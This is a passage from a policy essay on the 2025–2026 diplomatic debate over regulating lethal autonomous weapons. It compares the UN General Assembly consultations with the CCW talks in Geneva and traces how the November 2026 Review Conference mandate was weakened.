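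Acheson (2025), in *It’s Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them*, describes at least 96 states as "participating actively". Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) suggests fewer active participants, listing 39 states that took the floor in their own name. Another 16 were represented only in the joint statement against a parallel process that Australia read out. The Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the signatories.

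Only 20 states spoke in the five thematic sessions, and Austria, El Salvador and Ireland spoke in all five. The six countries that Varella had accused of blocking the Geneva talks all spoke in the session on the GGE, after its chair's briefing, but only Russia also spoke in a thematic session, the one on legal issues. The states most likely to resist a broad treaty therefore said little about the subjects that would widen its scope.

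The consultations did cover those subjects, with briefings from the UN human rights office in the legal session and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime in the security session. Algeria said that autonomous weapons challenge the right to life by taking human judgement out of decisions to kill. Malawi warned of algorithms that kill people because of their skin colour or gender. Privacy International, a campaign group, objected that armies and police forces would use people's data without their consent, possibly to target them. In its statement, WILPF predicted that governments would use the weapons to suppress protest and repress migrants. Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need* adds that many Global South countries feared the weapons would spread to armed groups.

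Campaign groups spoke in all the working sessions in New York, unlike in Geneva in November 2023. But the parties in Geneva closed their meeting when they turned to the draft report and the mandate, and the delegates in New York had no text to negotiate. The New York meeting therefore showed that the Assembly can hold an open discussion, but not that it would stay open during a negotiation.

Acheson concluded that the consultations had widened the debate and included states missing from the GGE, as intended, and that governments should now start and conclude treaty negotiations. The editorial is inconsistent about how many participants wanted to ban systems that can target people. Acheson first writes that "several" supported a ban on systems that can target people or that lack meaningful human control, but later that "most participants" were clear that the only solution is to ban every system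 that can target people. "Several" is probably right, because Human Rights Watch, which wants the same ban, reported only that most of the states calling for a treaty advocated prohibiting unpredictable systems.

The meeting also helped the forum that Acheson wanted states to leave. Austria's ambassador Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, said the meeting had given the GGE's chair a more diverse and comprehensive view. The ICRC's president, Spoljaric (2025), in *Preserving human control over the use of force*, had opened the meeting by crediting the GGE with some progress. Stop Killer Robots asked for a second meeting in New York and a resolution aimed at negotiating a treaty in 2026, but the Assembly provided neither that autumn.

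The consultations could not test whether a majority would negotiate without the objectors. Estimates of that majority depend on what is being counted. Varella and Acheson put support for a binding instrument at more than 100 states in 2023, and Human Rights Watch put support for negotiating one at more than 120 in May 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the lower figure of 98 for November 2026.

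Because abstentions don't count, even 98 votes would make a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly, as long as no more than 49 states voted against. For comparison, 44 states voted against the 2024 resolution supporting the nuclear ban treaty. But a government that wants a treaty may not want to negotiate it outside the CCW. Of the 76 states that Human Rights Watch counted in September 2026 as ready to move to negotiations, 70 were parties to the CCW, and they were being asked to support talks in the CCW.

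## The case for staying in the CCW, and where the two sides part

Governments that want to keep talks on autonomous weapons in the CCW disagree about what those talks should produce. Algeria and El Salvador want to negotiate a binding treaty there, while Russia and the United States want voluntary guidelines at most. When Russia or the United States defends the Geneva talks, it is also defending its own veto. That does not make the arguments wrong, and states that don't want to block anything make some of the same ones.

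### The argument for one forum

The CCW's parties include governments likely to build and use these weapons, among them Russia, the United States, Israel, India and South Korea. A rule they helped write and accepted would cover the arsenals that matter most. Deciding by consensus helps keep them in the talks, because a government that nobody can outvote risks little by taking part.

Another argument for staying in the CCW is expertise. In October 2025 Singapore, which had recently joined the CCW, told the First Committee that the GGE was the "appropriate forum for practical multidisciplinary discussions", according to the machine-made record in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025). Much of the group's work is close drafting that needs military and legal advisers. For instance, the draft the chair presented in January 2026 restored the word "identify" beside "select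 and engage" in the description of the weapons. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports fears that this would narrow the definition, presumably because a manufacturer could argue that the definition excludes a system that relies on someone else to identify its targets. Delegates to a conference of 193 states could catch such points too, but many of them would be new to the subject.

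Another argument for staying in the CCW is that a separate process could cause the talks to lose momentum. Speaking for 21 states in May 2025, Australia said that a process outside the GGE "would take us backwards rather than forwards" (quoted in Acheson (2025), *It’s Time to Write the Rules on AWS*). The fear is reasonable, because small governments have few disarmament diplomats to send to two sets of meetings, and a government that disliked a draft in Geneva could refuse to settle anything there until it saw what the talks in New York produced.

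Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States also objected in New York to any "parallel" work, and all four have resisted binding rules in Geneva. The United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising a Guardian report. Russia's delegate told the First Committee in October 2025 that the GGE was "the optimal platform for discussing this topic". The delegate may have chosen the word "discussing" deliberately, since Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Russia and the United States prefer open-ended discussions to negotiations.

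Critics of the CCW will find it harder to dismiss Algeria and El Salvador, which cannot be taking part in the Geneva talks to block a treaty. At the same First Committee meeting, Algeria called the GGE essential for negotiating a binding instrument, and El Salvador recalled that it had joined other countries in proposing a sixth CCW protocol.

### New York in support of Geneva

Austria has led the Assembly's resolutions while pressing for a treaty in the CCW. Austria and six other states (Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed a quick negotiation there in October 2026. On this middle view, the Assembly widens the debate, hears from states outside the convention and then urges the CCW to act. Malaysia, which has not joined the CCW, welcomed the New York consultations and said it was still following the work in Geneva. Acheson reports that most participants in the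 consultations described them as complementary to the CCW's work.

The 2026 resolution follows the same approach. Løvold reports that the First Committee used it to urge the CCW to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Three of the five had objected to work outside the GGE, yet they now opposed a request for negotiations inside the CCW. They may have resented the Assembly telling the CCW what to do, but the simpler explanation is that they object to a treaty more than to the forum for negotiating it. That explanation also fits Acheson's description of them as habitual blockers.

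By then RCW's writers had moved closer to Austria's position. In March 2026, three years after Acheson had called for leaving the CCW, Varella urged delegations to launch negotiations at its Review Conference that November. This may not have been a change of mind, since campaigners could hardly ignore the one conference that might produce a mandate, and a failure there would strengthen the argument for going elsewhere.

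### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

The rolling text had five parts, which delegates called boxes. Box I described the weapons and Box II restated existing humanitarian law. Box III set out duties specific to autonomous weapons, including "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Box IV covered matters such as bias and making sure that people understand the systems.

Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called the September 2025 session productive but thought states still differed significantly over the definition and human control. Varella reports that in March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations replied that this would not protect civilians. Some governments also objected that such concepts do not appear in existing humanitarian law.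 Pakistan answered that the test should be whether the safeguards can meet present-day challenges, and Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

Campaigners already had complaints about the draft. In January, observers told the chair that the draft should require legal reviews, testing and training, not just recommend them. Some wanted an explicit ban on systems that target people. Others objected to a paragraph that would let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons for training and for working out countermeasures. The chair said he had taken the paragraph from the cluster munitions treaty, but one participant pointed out that he had left out that treaty's reporting requirements.

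AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the report the GGE adopted in September as a text defining the weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch thought the report was a sufficient foundation for negotiations, despite cuts to its references to ethics and to international law beyond humanitarian law.

Support for negotiating had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, counts 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text in September 2025, 46 by the end of that year and 76 in September 2026. A statement from the African Group contributed to the largest increase, in March 2026, when 26 states declared their support for the first time. Most CCW parties were among the 76. Stop Killer Robots noted that the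 earlier, smaller group already included states that had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons.

This is the best evidence for staying in Geneva, because it shows that a majority, including some likely users of the weapons, is forming inside the forum. But the 76 states endorsed drafts under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the final cuts, so the number does not measure support for the report that the GGE adopted. A majority also cannot force a decision in the CCW. Forty-four states submitted their call for negotiations as a working paper to the parties' annual meeting in November 2025. That meeting had been shortened from three days to one and concentrated on administrative and procedural decisions, according to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025).

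The objectors took part in the drafting. By the last morning of the September session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more. A defender of the CCW can argue that the forum exists for this kind of participation, since the same governments had said little about the substance in New York. A critic can reply that these governments used the time to weaken the text, and Human Rights Watch's account supports this for Russia and the United States.

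### The Review Conference's decision

When the parties met in Geneva on 16 November, they had two proposed timetables for a treaty. Austria, Brazil and their five partners wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, the incoming chair of one of the conference's main committees, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. Stanciuc reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

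On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda in a dispute over whether the European Union, an observer, could speak. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen that the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week.

The table takes the mandate's wording from Løvold's reconstruction in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and parts of the account are second-hand because the meeting was closed.

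| Date | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028 |
| 19 November, evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would codify existing humanitarian law and develop further rules "where appropriate" |
| 21 November, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
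| 21 November, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Under the final mandate, states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" under international humanitarian law, and the GGE will report back in 2028. This is a small step forward from the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument, but the legal status of the result remains as open as before. Human Rights Watch (2022) had blamed the CCW's earlier failures on consensus, a lack of deadlines, threats to inclusivity and the lack of a common purpose. The new mandate sets a deadline, but the other three problems remain.

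Russia reportedly resisted both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation is said to have insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Stanciuc cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. According to a Brazilian diplomat, Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

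According to the Associated Press, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could look half empty. The ICRC regretted the outcome. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and in October it had said that states should reject anything less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources". In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard".

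The Associated Press and Løvold quote nobody from RCW, but in March Varella had asked for negotiations on an instrument that would prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. The mandate includes neither the negotiations nor the prohibitions, because the parties removed both.

A defender of the CCW can still point out that Russia and the United States have agreed to work to a deadline on an instrument, which no General Assembly resolution has led them to do. The commitment is weak, because either country can reject the result in 2028.

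### Whether a treaty needs the main military powers

A weapons treaty that Russia and the United States refuse to join will achieve little if such treaties work mainly by binding the states that own the weapons. Acheson, drawing on the landmine treaty, replies that a ban also changes the behaviour of states outside it. Companies in member countries stop making parts, allied forces become reluctant to join operations that use the weapon, and governments that go on using it face political consequences.

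That reply is weaker for autonomous weapons than for landmines. Inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers destroy them. Autonomy may be a software setting on a drone that can also fly under human control, so outsiders would struggle to prove that a government had broken a ban, and without proof it is hard to shame that government. Autonomous weapons also appeal more to militaries than landmines do. In October 2026, a month before the Review Conference, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

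On the other hand, to get the main powers' consent in 2026, states dropped references to ethics and wider international law from the GGE's report and left any promise of prohibitions out of the November mandate. States are therefore choosing between a stronger text without Russia and the United States and a weaker one that those two might still refuse. On that comparison, the year's events support RCW's position.

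The assumption that other producers would follow has less support. Bot Mutiny reports that on 22 October France, Germany and Italy were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate. A month later France and Germany were asking for something less than a binding protocol, and Britain and Japan were resisting binding rules altogether. If all four stayed outside a new treaty, it would probably start with a smaller share of the weapon's producers than the cluster munitions process had. The value of a treaty outside the CCW may depend more on these middle-ranking military powers than on Russia or the United States, which nobody expects to join.

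### Whether a second forum harms the first

The GGE's record since May 2025 does not support Australia's warning. In the 16 months after the New York consultations, the group completed its report, and the number of states ready to negotiate on its text rose sharply. Acheson's view that the two forums complement each other fits these facts better.

This was a mild test, though, because the New York consultations lasted only two days and the Assembly scheduled no more. A defender of the CCW can say that the Geneva talks went well because the Assembly stepped back. The number of supporting states doesn't prove that the New York consultations helped, either. States announced their support in Geneva, largely through joint statements that Brazil and the African Group organised there, and many might have done so anyway.

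The last night of the Review Conference suggests a better argument for a second forum. Under consensus, Austria and Brazil could also have used a veto, to refuse the word "elaborate". But that would have left the GGE with no mandate, which suits governments that want no rules, so the veto is more useful to them than to governments that want a treaty. If the treaty's supporters had another forum ready, they could reject a weak text and negotiate there, and the objectors would have to consider whether they would rather help shape the treaty.

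The threat to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW has to be believable, and so far it hasn't been. In October Belgium warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW, but in November it accepted a mandate that didn't include a treaty. Russia might also disregard a treaty made elsewhere, as it has the bans on landmines and cluster munitions.

SIPRI (2025) had said that states would have to extend, adapt or replace the existing mechanisms at the end of 2026. They extended the GGE and adapted its task slightly. Rauf expects any independent process like Norway's on cluster munitions to depend on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the states that want a treaty are willing to act if it produces nothing. Tegmark and Løvold want those states to act now.
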